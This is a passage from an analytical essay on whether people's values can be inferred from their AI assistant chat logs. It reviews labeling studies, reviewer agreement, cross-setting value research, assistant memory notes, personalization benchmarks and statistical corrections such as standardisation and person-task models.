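The label "authenticity" was applied to users in 3.8% of subjective conversations. If these were split evenly between the marketer's, novelist's and applicant's senses of the word, each sense would appear in about 1.3%, roughly the same as simplicity, which is ninth on the list. The real split is unknown because the published totals don't show what users meant. Finer labels are possible, since Claude used both "authenticity" and "emotional authenticity" to label its own side of conversations about fiction.

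The people who reviewed Claude's labels also found it hard to decide which values were Claude's own. For example, if Claude writes a prayer for someone, it is unclear whether "religious devotion" is one of Claude's values. The reviewers found such cases harder to judge for real-world content like marketing than for short stories. The same question arises about the user who requests the prayer, who might be a believer or might be a secretary preparing the parish newsletter.

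### Standards for one's work

A defender of broad labels can reply that a standard for one's work is a value. Huang and colleagues cite the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who saw values as standards that guide ongoing activities. By that definition, a seller who feels compelled to fix a clumsy title values clarity, even if it never comes up outside the shop. A seller who complains that a title is hard to read may also be showing some care for its readers.

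Researchers who use open-ended labels might even find values that questionnaires miss. Huang and colleagues note that few established lists of human values include intellectual standards such as logical coherence. A researcher who allowed only Schwartz's ten values would have to classify an editor's devotion to clear prose as achievement or conformity, or leave it out.

This is a good argument for treating clarity as a possible value, but it doesn't show that everyone who gets the label holds it. We would expect someone who values clarity to ask for it even when the task doesn't require it, or to choose it over something else they want, for example by picking a readable title over a cluttered one that sells better. The WildChat user wanted the title to be both short and easy for search engines to find, and nothing in the conversation shows which they would have given up. The label "clarity"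 reasonably describes what this user asked for, but we can only guess whether they value it.

### How far people agree with the labels, and with each other

Six reviewers checked Claude's labels for users' values in 80 conversations and accepted the labels for 75 of them (93.8%, with a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points). The 98.8% in the paper's introduction is for Claude's own values. Users had submitted these conversations as feedback, so they may not be typical. Some of the accepted labels were presumably "none", which is often easy to judge. If "none" was as common as in the main sample, it was the label for about 44 of the 80 conversations. If all five rejected labels were among the other 36, the reviewers accepted 86% of the labels that named a value.

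The reviewers had to think of the values they would have listed, then check that Claude's list covered them and that its reasoning inferred neither too much nor too little. This should catch invented values, but a reviewer who reads "clarity" beside a plausible explanation may accept a label they would never have chosen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this kind of influence by having 410 annotators assign themes to quotes from community discussions. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. The model then scored significantly better when the researchers graded it against those labels. Thinking of their own labels first may have partly protected Huang and colleagues' reviewers from this influence.

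Huang and colleagues didn't test whether two reviewers would agree, which they acknowledge as a limitation. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) suggests that this could matter. Twelve people judged 1,000 Russian texts, two to each text, and chose each text's main value from Schwartz's list of ten. At least one of the two agreed with the language models' label for 95.0% of the texts, but both did for only 61.1%. The two people chose the same value as each other 62.4% of the time. Having to pick a single value lowers agreement, because a text can express more than one. Even so, nearly every label can have some human support while people often disagree about the best one.

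*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of conversations in which people seek advice, used a stricter check. Two annotators labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and the researchers compared the model's disagreement with each annotator to the annotators' disagreement with each other. On five of six features, the model agreed with one or both annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers add that "reliability is not validity". Two annotators could agree on the label "conciseness" for the seller and still be wrong about what the seller cares about.

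The definition of a value may matter more than labelling errors. Huang and colleagues found user values in 45.1% of conversations with their first prompt and 64.3% of the same conversations with their second, because the second also included values that a user strongly implied. Reviewers accepted 93.8% of answers to the first prompt and 90.0% of answers to the second. Even if every rejected answer was wrong about whether values were present, and every error widened the gap, errors would account for only about 16 of the 19 points. The samples are too small to be certain, but the reviewers probably found both prompts' answers reasonable for many conversations in which the two disagree.

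Labelling errors that look minor can change a study's conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models redo labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies in *Large Language Model Hacking*, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and the labels hid real effects more often than they produced false ones. Newer models should do better, since the risk fell as performance improved. Mistakes were most common for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, so the large gap between fiction and software in Huang and colleagues' data is more reliable than the ranking of two values a tenth of a point apart.

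Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, tested agreement on a much larger scale. They trained 1,079 Americans to recognize 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory. Each person then rated 30 of 5,211 posts from the social network X for how strongly they expressed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201, where 1 would mean that they put the values in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. The correlation between one person and the consensus of the others was 0.260. GPT-4o, without special training, had a correlation of 0.165 with individual people.

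These figures exaggerate the disagreement. Most ratings were 0, so small differences can reorder the whole list. If two people each see one value in a post, but different ones, they score about −0.05, even though they agree that 17 other values are missing. If both see no values, the calculation excludes the pair. On the original scale, the average person's rating was 1.1 points from the consensus. The gap was 1.6 for caring and humility and 0.4 for personal security.

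People's own values also affected which values they saw in posts. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and stimulation, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they would find it in a post. Using one model to label every conversation removes such differences between labellers, but any bias the model has then affects the whole count.

Unlike posts on X, requests to an assistant usually make clear what the person wants. Two people reading "make this title shorter" would almost certainly agree that the user wants a shorter title, but they could easily disagree about whether that is a value, and training them on Schwartz's definitions might not settle it.

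### What silence can mean

Suppose safety is missing from the labels of five users. The first was formatting a spreadsheet, so safety wasn't relevant. The second was planning a reunion with toddlers and took safety for granted. The third asked for help finding an apartment and didn't mention that she was leaving a violent husband. The fourth wrote that safety comes first while asking whether a car seat was legal, but the filter removed the question because it was factual. The fifth climbs cliffs without a rope and doesn't much care about safety. The labels don't distinguish the fifth user from the third, to whom safety may matter more than anything else.

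Researchers can partly separate these cases by measuring how relevant each value is to a request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a model score each value as absent, somewhat relevant or central. Combining such scores with labels for voiced values would let researchers exclude cases like the spreadsheet, where the unvoiced value is irrelevant to the request. Silence about a central value is more informative, but the user could still be taking the value for granted, withholding it or indifferent to it.

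People may leave a value unstated because the assistant already satisfies it. *WildReward* (2026) reports that of 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from WildChat, only 1% gave positive feedback on the previous reply. Some of the other replies must also have satisfied people who didn't say so. Someone who wants a warm letter has no reason to ask for warmth if the first draft is warm. As assistants get better at writing clearly, users may ask for clarity less often but care about it just as much.

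Withheld values are harder to study, since people hide them from researchers too. Some participants in Koo and colleagues' study held back conversations they considered too sensitive, even after learning that the researchers wouldn't keep the text. Huang and colleagues left out still more values by removing rare labels.

Koo and colleagues give someone who mocks traditional customs the lowest rating for tradition, but they code someone who never mentions such customs as "no data". The distinction can make a large difference, because their model could rate tradition in only 18% of conversations. If the same share held for someone whose rated conversations averaged 4 out of 5, scoring the rest as 1 would lower their average to about 1.5 and make them appear to reject tradition.

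*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), a study of Reddit, first determines whether a sentence expresses a value and then whether it supports or violates that value. According to Epstein and colleagues, the study found strong opposition to conformity in forums such as r/Vegan. A count of the values people endorse would not distinguish someone who attacks conformity every day from someone who never thinks about it. Huang and colleagues' lists have this limitation because they record the values a user expresses but have no code for opposition to a value.

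A "no data" code can also mislead if researchers ignore the conversations that receive it. Someone who cares little about tradition may mention it only once a year, when a grandmother's birthday calls for it, and speak of it warmly. An average over rated conversations would give that person the same high score as someone who speaks warmly of tradition every week. Researchers could show the difference by publishing the share of conversations that received a rating beside each average.

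## Studies that compare the same people across settings and measures

Totals from a chat log don't show whether the people who voice a value in one kind of task also voice it in another. Suppose Dina, Eli and Farid have the same number of conversations about holidays and about job offers. The table gives the share of conversations in which each person voices family as a value, with two made-up possibilities for the job offers.

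| | Holidays | Job offers, case A | Job offers, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Eli | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Farid | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| All three | 40% | 10% | 10% |

A researcher with pooled data sees only the bottom row, which is the same in both cases. In case A, Dina voices family as a value more often than Farid whatever the task, as we would expect if family ranks higher among her priorities. In case B, the person who voices it most when planning a holiday voices it least when weighing a job. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only if their data link each person's conversations.

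The drop from 40% to 10% is a large effect of the task, but in case A lasting differences between people remain. So evidence that voiced values change with the task doesn't show that people lack stable priorities. Researchers also need to know whether people rank in the same order across tasks.

In pooled data, the people who ask about holidays may also differ from those who ask about jobs, so a difference in the values voiced could come from the people rather than the tasks. Following the same people across both tasks rules this out.

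### Teenagers as students, relatives and citizens

Psychologists have used questionnaires to test whether people rank their values in the same order across settings. In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) had teenagers in Israel and Germany rate the importance of 12 qualities, such as being creative, polite, successful or helpful. The teenagers rated each quality once "as a family member", once "as a student" and once as an Israeli or a German. The qualities represented four of Schwartz's values: self-direction, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

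Among 2,008 teenagers from the majority populations of Israel and Germany, ratings of the same value in different roles always correlated positively. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.60, averaging 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a teenager who rates a value higher than a classmate does in one role will also rate it higher in another role about 64% of the time in Israel and 67% in Germany, compared with 50% if ratings in the two roles were unrelated.

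The true consistency could be higher, because three ratings measure a value imprecisely. The scales had an average reliability of 0.65, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The usual correction for this would raise the two averages to about 0.65 and 0.80. But the teenagers rated the same 12 words several times in one sitting. Someone who dislikes the word "obedient" may have rated it low in every role, which would make their values look more consistent than they are.

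The importance of values also changed with the role. Daniel and colleagues cite earlier work in which young people rated achievement high and benevolence low as students, but rated benevolence, conformity and tradition high as family members. These teenagers therefore look more like case A than case B, though they kept their order only loosely.

The results for minorities in Germany, who also rated their values as members of their ethnic group, were closer to case B. Their ratings of self-direction and conformity in that role correlated negatively with their ratings of the same values in other roles. For example, a teenager from a Turkish family in Bremen who valued independence more than her peers did when answering as a student would tend to value it less than they did when answering as a member of her ethnic group. A researcher who had only her answers as a student could wrongly conclude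 that she valued independence more than her peers in both roles. In Israel, the corresponding correlations were positive.

People also differ in how much their values depend on the setting. *Value differentiation in adolescence* (2012), a study of 3,497 young people in the same two countries, found that values differed more between roles among older teenagers and among immigrants. A log from one setting could therefore reflect some people's values more accurately than others'.

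I expect people to be less consistent in the values they voice to an assistant than in these ratings. The questionnaire names each value, so a teenager can rate how much politeness matters at school even if she never talks about it there. In a chat, something has to bring the value to mind before she voices it.

### Variable behavior with a stable average

Someone may voice family on Monday and not on Tuesday, yet voice it about equally often every year. The accidents of particular days tend to cancel out in an average, so an average can be much more stable than the behavior that goes into it. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation we would expect between two averages:

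$$R = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, across people, between how strongly they show a value in one conversation and in another, and $n$ is the number of conversations in each average. If $r$ is 0.1, one conversation is almost useless for predicting the next, but two averages of 50 conversations each would correlate at about 0.85.

If a researcher split every user's log in half and the halves correlated at 0.85, that would show a stable difference between people, but the difference might be limited to the tasks in the log. Suppose all the conversations are about coding, and a single coding conversation correlates at only 0.05 with a single conversation about family life. The average of 50 coding conversations would then correlate at about 0.42 with the average of 50 family conversations. With 500 of each, the correlation would rise only to 0.49, and it could never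 exceed 0.5.

A stable average is therefore better evidence of a priority if it covers many kinds of situations. Similarly, in Koo and colleagues' study of chats between people, one participant's value profile came closest to his questionnaire answers in his longest relationship. He attributed this to the relationship's length and how much of his life it covered.

### Chats with friends, relatives and colleagues

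Koo and colleagues studied whether people express different values in different relationships. Their 18 participants uploaded 79 chat histories from services such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack, each containing the participant's messages with one other person or group. The researchers' software split each history into separate conversations wherever more than two hours passed between messages, and a language model rated each conversation on ten values.

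For each relationship, the researchers built a value profile from 70% of the conversations. They then matched each conversation they had set aside to the most similar of that person's profiles. The match was correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and accuracy was above chance for 16 of the 18 people.

The values people express in chats seem to differ between relationships, but the method matched most conversations to the wrong relationship. This may be because people express much the same values to everyone, or because the ratings of single conversations are too noisy to show the differences. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

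Before seeing any results, participants also said how much they agreed with statements such as "I show more achievement toward my advisor than toward my friends." Of the non-neutral answers, 71.2% matched the software's result on the direction of the difference, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

This figure applies only to fairly clear differences. For each person, the software chose up to ten statements about the largest statistically significant differences it had found. The researchers argue that people are poor judges of subtle differences in how they come across, so disagreement about those would be hard to interpret. That is sensible, but agreement would probably be lower for differences picked at random. Choosing the largest differences may also have made the software less accurate, because someone with four chat histories has 60 possible comparisons, and about three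 would look significant by chance even if the relationships didn't differ.

A more serious problem is that the topic could explain both results. One participant strongly expressed the value of achievement in a Discord group about speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible), and he attributed this to what the group talked about. If most of its conversations are about beating records, software could recognize the group by its topic even if he brings the same priorities to every relationship. He would also agree that he expresses achievement more there, because he knows what the group is for.

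Roles can have a similar effect. Another participant led one group project and was an ordinary member of another. He showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, and his power ratings rose over the term as he guided the others more.

Koo and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, because they count topic, role and platform as parts of a relationship. But anyone inferring priorities has to separate them. Researchers could compare how a person discusses one topic, such as a holiday, with a parent and with a friend. They could also check whether people who show more achievement than others with friends also do so with colleagues. The published analyses don't test this, and 18 people would be too few for a precise answer. With a correlation of 0.4 in a sample that size, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7.

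The participants were also mostly young and at ease with technology, with a median age of 19.5, and they chose which chats to share. More importantly, they were writing to different people. Someone who asks an AI assistant for coding help and then for family advice changes the task while keeping the same listener, so the study can't show how much the values that person voices would change.

### A month with a companion bot

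Yun and colleagues compared people's chats with their answers to a values questionnaire. The 20 participants chatted with "Day", a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and played a good friend. On average, each person had 8.5 sessions over 24 days, sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting. The questionnaire had 57 items, three for each of 19 values. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then predicted each person's answers from their chats.

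The model chose the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 63.6% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret alone because people give similar answers to many items. For example, if nearly everyone says that forming their own opinions matters to them, a model can score well on that item by giving the same answer for everyone.

For each value, the researchers also calculated a *weighted kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows nine of the 19 values.

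| Value | Same answer | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Caring for people close to you | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Freedom to decide your own actions | 42.9% | 73.0% | 0.32 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| A secure and stable society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Protecting your public image | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
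| Independent thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The model's predictions for independent thought were within one point of participants' answers three-quarters of the time, but its kappa was almost zero. The questionnaire was partly responsible, because participants' answers to its three items on independent thought were barely related to each other (a reliability of 0.18). Across all 19 values, the average kappa was about 0.25, so the chats helped the model predict people's answers only slightly.

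The model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues don't report the size of these errors, but they suspect that the model's training data biased it toward openness to change.

The errors could also come from what people have occasion to talk about. People make decisions in almost any chat, and the model that Koo and colleagues used could rate self-direction in over 94% of conversations. Tradition came up far less often, since people usually mention it only around an occasion like a wedding or a religious holiday. A model that gives low ratings to values people don't mention will then rate tradition too low. Similarly, one participant had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up.

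Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model to fill in the questionnaire for someone without giving it that person's chats. If it still rated self-direction too high and tradition too low for a typical participant, the bias would come mainly from the model. A newer model might correct that bias and draw better inferences from hints, but it would still have little evidence about subjects the person never mentions.

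### Did the chats contain a personal signal?

The same participants also rated AI-written answers to five questions from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), without knowing how the AI had produced each answer. One question was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and participants had written the other three themselves as questions they might ask a possible friend. Answers based on a person's chats averaged 77%, compared with 73% for answers based on their questionnaire, 51% for those based on random values, and 35% for those meant to express the opposite of their views.

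The 26-point gap between chats and random values is good evidence that the chats revealed something about these people. The gap was also large for the two questions that everyone answered, at 25 points for wealth and 32 for community. The chats' 4-point lead over the questionnaire is too small to mean much with 20 participants.

It is less clear how much of the signal came from values. Participants rated both what an answer said and how it sounded, and only the answers based on chats could imitate the participants' writing style. Some of the participants' own questions were about hobbies or personality types, so a fact from the chats could make an answer sound right.

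Random values are also a weak baseline. The participants averaged 23 years old, many were students, and the researchers had recruited them through their own networks, so an answer based on another participant's chats might have sounded fairly right too. Without a comparison to such answers, we can't tell how much the AI had learned about each individual and how much about young people like them.

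When participants saw unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on the questionnaire to the one based on their chats. The chats may have been more useful for imitating a person's writing than for ranking their values.

One participant explained the limits of the chats by saying "my job is just a certain part of my life". She said that if she kept telling the AI about work, it would base its whole impression of her on that.

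Day gave people much more opportunity than a work assistant would to talk about subjects other than work. In its chats, 16% of the topics concerned work, 23% other people and 19% leisure. An assistant that helps with spreadsheets usually waits for the next request, but Day was instructed to bring up new topics to learn more about the user. Before each session, another model planned the conversation, and one version of the planning instructions included questions about the user's core motivations, fears and values.

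Predictions based on the same number of messages from a work assistant would therefore probably be less accurate. But some people who have used an assistant for years have far more than 159 messages in their logs. Those logs may also include real decisions, such as whether to accept a job in another city, which could reveal more about their priorities than small talk does.

### Consistent values or consistent habits

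A person who voices the same value in many tasks may just be in the habit of typing the same words. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. In each opening message, they separated what the user wanted from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you".

Regular users kept bringing new kinds of requests, about two for every three conversations, but within about five conversations they settled on two to four ways of phrasing them. Users who wrote "please" in at least one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

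One user in the study asked for a description of customer service roles, a story and an explanation of an article, each time requesting "simple words only" and setting a word limit. A model labelling these conversations would probably list simplicity as a value in all three, so the user would seem to hold that value across very different tasks. The user may love plain language, or may have repeated the instruction out of habit because it worked. Zhu and colleagues studied phrasing, not values, and counted this instruction as part of the request.

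Habits and values can also go together, since someone who cares about politeness is likely to start with "please" and keep using it. The researchers tried to separate the effect of early use from lasting differences between people by giving each user their own baseline in the statistical model. I don't think this solves the problem, because whether someone wrote "please" early on is also a fixed fact about that user, so the model can't distinguish a habit that began by chance from lifelong good manners. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. An experiment could suggest randomly assigned opening phrases to new users and track which ones they keep using.

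Two other results show that users sometimes depart from their habitual phrasing. When they sought emotional support, they departed from it nearly twice as much as in a random selection of their conversations. When 246 users switched from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again.

Changes such as switching to a new assistant could help separate habits from values. Suppose someone who used to type "simple words only" asks her new assistant to write so that her grandmother could follow. She has expressed much the same value in new words, so she is less likely to be just repeating a habit.

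The WildChat study also has weaknesses. It examined only opening messages, its data date from 2023 and 2024, and it identified users by internet address. A family sharing an address would count as one user, but that should make habits look weaker than they are.

### What people say when asked

Repetition can have other causes, and researchers may need to ask people about them. Someone who asks for accuracy five times may care about it deeply, or may have received four wrong answers. Similarly, *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), which combined logs with questionnaires, notes that extra messages can mean different things in different tasks. They may show that a user with an open-ended task is working out what they want, or that a user who is comparing options or checking facts is uncertain or resistant.

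Interviews also reveal values that people don't express in chats. Koo and colleagues interviewed one participant who said he valued achievement far more than his conversations showed. Another texted his friends but called his father about anything substantial, so his chats with his father would contain the least about the matters he took most seriously. Similarly, Cara's log contains little about family because she talks to her sister instead.

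The same rating can also have different meanings. One woman in that study read the conversations behind her ratings for security in two work relationships. She found that one rating reflected her cautious wording when she asked for permission to start a study, while the other reflected her concern about data privacy.

But people's direct answers also depend on the setting. The teenagers in Israel and Germany answered differently when the question began "as a student". In the companion-bot study, some participants had misread questionnaire items. One participant said Koreans tend to choose middle answers. Another hesitated to say she wanted a "secure and stable" country because it might make her sound like a Republican. Several said recent news or conversations had influenced their answers.

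People may also describe themselves as they would like to be. One participant rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2. She thought the difference was fair, because she cared a lot about nature but did little to protect it. Her rating may measure how much she values nature, and the model's rating how often that value affects what she does.

Asking people about their values can also change their answers. The man who had rated his country's security 5 read the model's explanation that he didn't really think about the subject, and began to agree with it. He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent explanation may have led him to give up a value he held. Koo and colleagues reduced this risk by having participants answer both questionnaires before seeing any results.

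When a log and a questionnaire disagree, which one is more accurate depends on the value being measured. A questionnaire is the better guide to values that never come up in conversation, because it covers all of them. For values that people like to claim, a log is better because nobody was asking them to describe themselves.

Researchers could learn more by collecting both conversations and questionnaire answers from many users of an ordinary assistant. The data collection for *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, suggests that this is feasible. In February 2026, 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated their full ChatGPT histories, an average of about 160 conversations each, and answered a short survey about their backgrounds. If a similar project added a values questionnaire, researchers could check whether people who voice family as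 a value more than others when planning holidays also voice it more when weighing job offers, and whether they rank it higher on the questionnaire. With 1,000 people who had brought both tasks to the assistant, the correlation between the tasks would have a margin of error of about 0.06.

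## Estimating a person's priorities from logs, and whether to try

Assistants already build profiles of their users from conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have a *memory*, a store of short notes about the user that carries over from one conversation to the next. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), assistants increasingly put all of these notes into the model's instructions at the start of every new conversation. A note from a conversation about a product listing can therefore affect a later answer about a family reunion.

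### From a request to a trait

Imagine a shop owner who asks an assistant ten times for shorter product titles, and the assistant saves the note "User values conciseness". A month later she asks for help with a eulogy for her father, and the assistant drafts four brisk sentences. Her requests supported a note about product titles, but nothing she wrote justified applying it to other writing.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 notes from data donated by 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without being asked. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that were worded differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports almost the same share, 95.36%, for 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory.

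About half of the notes in Dash and colleagues' data contained psychological information, and most of those were labelled "desire", a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals. The researchers take this as a sign that ChatGPT tends to record lasting facts about people rather than passing moods. But a desire can also pass quickly, and the label doesn't show how long it lasts.

GPT-4o compared the notes with each user's full history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", though the user could have been making a playlist for a friend. This check can catch invented notes but would miss the shop owner's problem, because her note would pass as a fair paraphrase.

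### Testing whether models know when a preference applies

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test how well models carry users' preferences into new tasks. They mostly concern preferences rather than values, most of the users are invented, and the models tested are older than the ones people use now.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, gave models a request and a stored preference. The model had to decide whether to ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. In one example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. Four models did so only 6% to 38% of the time, even though they were instructed to judge whether the preference applied. GPT-5 scored 12%. Three of the four scored 82% or more when a preference should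 dominate, so their main weakness was using preferences too readily. The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest of the four had the lowest score.

Pulipaka and colleagues looked for the same error in full answers. They paired 200 requests with notes from unrelated parts of the user's life and had each model answer each request three times. A model failed a request if a note clearly distorted any of the three answers. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The researchers had searched for cases that would make models fail, so errors should be less common in ordinary use. Failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when they swapped the notes between cases at random, so models seem to fail mostly when a note has a superficial connection to the request.

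A user's preferences are harder to infer when they conflict. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 histories of simulated users whose preferences depended on the context. One was a researcher who wanted a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen but to embrace computational ones when working with Dr. Park. After reading eight earlier conversations, a model had to infer what the user would want in a new request.

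None of the ten models reached 50% precision (the share of inferred preferences that were right) or 65% recall (the share of the user's preferences that the model found). The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, improved from 49% to 70% precision when the researchers gave it only the conversations from the right context. They also read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% relied on the wrong context. Replacing the conversations with summaries helped weaker models find more of the preferences, but precision stayed low. Memory systems may have the same problem, because a memory note is a kind of summary.

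Yang and Liu (2026), in *ProcessPrefBench*, used real conversations, though from only two people, one of whom is an author. They collected preferences about how to do a job, such as analyzing a product by who uses it rather than by its market share. They built 66 cases, each pairing a conversation that revealed such a preference with a different task from the same person, where the preference should apply but the request didn't repeat it. On a 0-to-2 scale of how well an answer reflected the preference, giving models the original conversation raised the average score by 0.20 points, and giving them a short statement of the preference raised it by 0.24.

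The share of answers with fabricated evidence also rose, from 5.8% to about 10% with either method. In the examples Yang and Liu describe, the preference was for specific evidence, and the model supplied specifics it had no source for. So an assistant can apply the right preference to the right task and still give a worse answer. Telling models to use a preference only if it was relevant made them miss some chances to use it, and for Qwen-Max this eliminated the whole gain. The preference applies to every task in the benchmark, so the results can't show how many errors the instruction would prevent on tasks where it doesn't apply.

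*Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users and found that many of the systems recalled a preference accurately but did poorly at acting on it.

### Learning from complaints and praise

A system could also learn from how people react to its answers. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for reactions such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Such reactions make up more than half of the later user messages in longer conversations.

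The researchers took answers that users had complained about in two logs and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, with or without seeing the complaint. They then trained two small models on the new answers from each log, which gave four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions, using the complaints raised scores in three comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it lowered scores in all four. One explanation they suggest is that learning from complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when a request already spells out what the person wants.

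Praise was unreliable too, because some users praised a model for harmful answers it should have refused to give. Liu and colleagues pooled feedback from many people, so they didn't test individual profiles. But these have the same problem, since a complaint about one answer may not apply to the next task.

### Giving everyone the same task mix

Chats do contain some personal signal, as Yun and colleagues found with their companion bot, and researchers have several ways to separate it from the effects of the task. The simplest is *standardisation*, which recomputes a frequency as if everyone had brought the same task mix:

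$$F^*_v = \sum_t w_t \, r_{t,v}$$

Here $r_{t,v}$ is still the person's own voicing rate for value $v$ in task $t$, but $w_t$ is the task's share in a common mix that the researcher chooses. If the common mix is half coding and half advice, Ana and Ben both have adjusted rates of 12.5% for efficiency and 15% for family. Cara had the lowest raw frequency for family but has the highest adjusted rate, at 30%.

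| Advice share in the common mix | Efficiency, all three | Family, Ana and Ben | Family, Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 15% | 30% |
| 80% | 8% | 24% | 48% |

The three people are now comparable, but which value ranks first still depends on the mix of tasks. Efficiency ranks first for all three when advice makes up 20% of the tasks, and family does when advice makes up half. No mix is neutral. The average user's mix would reflect the habits of one product's customers. Equal shares depend on how finely the researcher divides the tasks, since splitting advice into career, family and health advice would raise its total share from half to three-quarters. A mix based on how people spend their days might be the most meaningful, but logs don't record that.

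Standardisation also works best when the same people have the higher rate in every task. In the earlier case where Dina and Farid's order reverses, Dina voices family in 50% of holiday conversations and never when weighing job offers, while Farid's rates are 30% and 20%. No single number can describe how they differ, because the result depends on the mix of tasks. With equal shares of the two tasks, both come out at 25%. If holidays make up 80% of the mix, Dina leads by 40% to 28%, and if they make up 20%, Farid leads by 22% to 10%.

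### Comparing a person with others doing the same task

Another correction is to compare how often a person voices a value with the usual rate for the task. Suppose users in general voice family in 30% of advice conversations. We would then expect Cara to voice it in about six of her 20 advice conversations. She voices it in 12, which is 2.9 standard deviations above the expected number. If she had only five advice conversations and voiced family in three, her rate would still be 60%, but she would be only 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number, which could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues similarly compare observed and expected counts, but for all users together.

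This score removes the values that a task leads everyone to voice, such as clarity when the request is for a product title. It is valid only if the usual rate comes from the task and not from priorities people share. If nearly everyone who asks for advice voices family because nearly everyone cares deeply about it, the score removes that shared priority too, and most people appear to have no particular attachment to their families.

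The score also compares people with each other, while a priority is how a value ranks among one person's values. Cara could voice family twice as often as other people and still put her career first. Questionnaires can measure priorities because people answer the same kind of question about every value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for example, took answers from 959 Americans and scored each person's values relative to that person's average across all of them. Doing the same with voicing rates wouldn't measure priorities, because people have far more occasions in a log to voice efficiency than faith.

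### Separating the person from the task

A statistical model can estimate both effects at once:

$$\log\frac{p_{i,t,v}}{1-p_{i,t,v}} = a_{t,v} + b_{i,v}$$

Here $p_{i,t,v}$ is the probability that person $i$ voices value $v$ in a conversation about task $t$. The term $a_{t,v}$ is how readily the task brings out the value, and $b_{i,v}$ is how readily the person voices it regardless of the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 100%.

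In advice conversations, Cara's odds of voicing family are 60 to 40 and Ana's are 30 to 70, so Cara's are 3.5 times as high. The model assumes that this ratio holds in every task. If Ana would voice family in 40% of conversations about holidays, the model predicts 70% for Cara, even if Cara has never asked about holidays. It can also combine weak evidence from many tasks and pull the estimates for people with few conversations toward the average. This prevents extreme estimates based on little data, but it also makes unusual people with short logs look ordinary.

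The constant ratio is a strong assumption. It fails for Dina and Farid, and it would have failed for the minority teenagers in Germany whose ratings of independence in one role ran opposite to their ratings in others. A researcher can add a term for each combination of person and task, but then needs many conversations for each one and can no longer predict what someone will voice in a new task.

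The model also needs data from people who bring more than one kind of task. If programmers only wrote code and everyone else only asked for advice, we couldn't tell whether family came up in advice because of the task or because of the people who asked for it. Even with good data, $b_{i,v}$ reflects any lasting feature of how a person writes, so someone who types "simple words only" out of habit would get a high score for simplicity.

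### Tasks a person rarely or never brings

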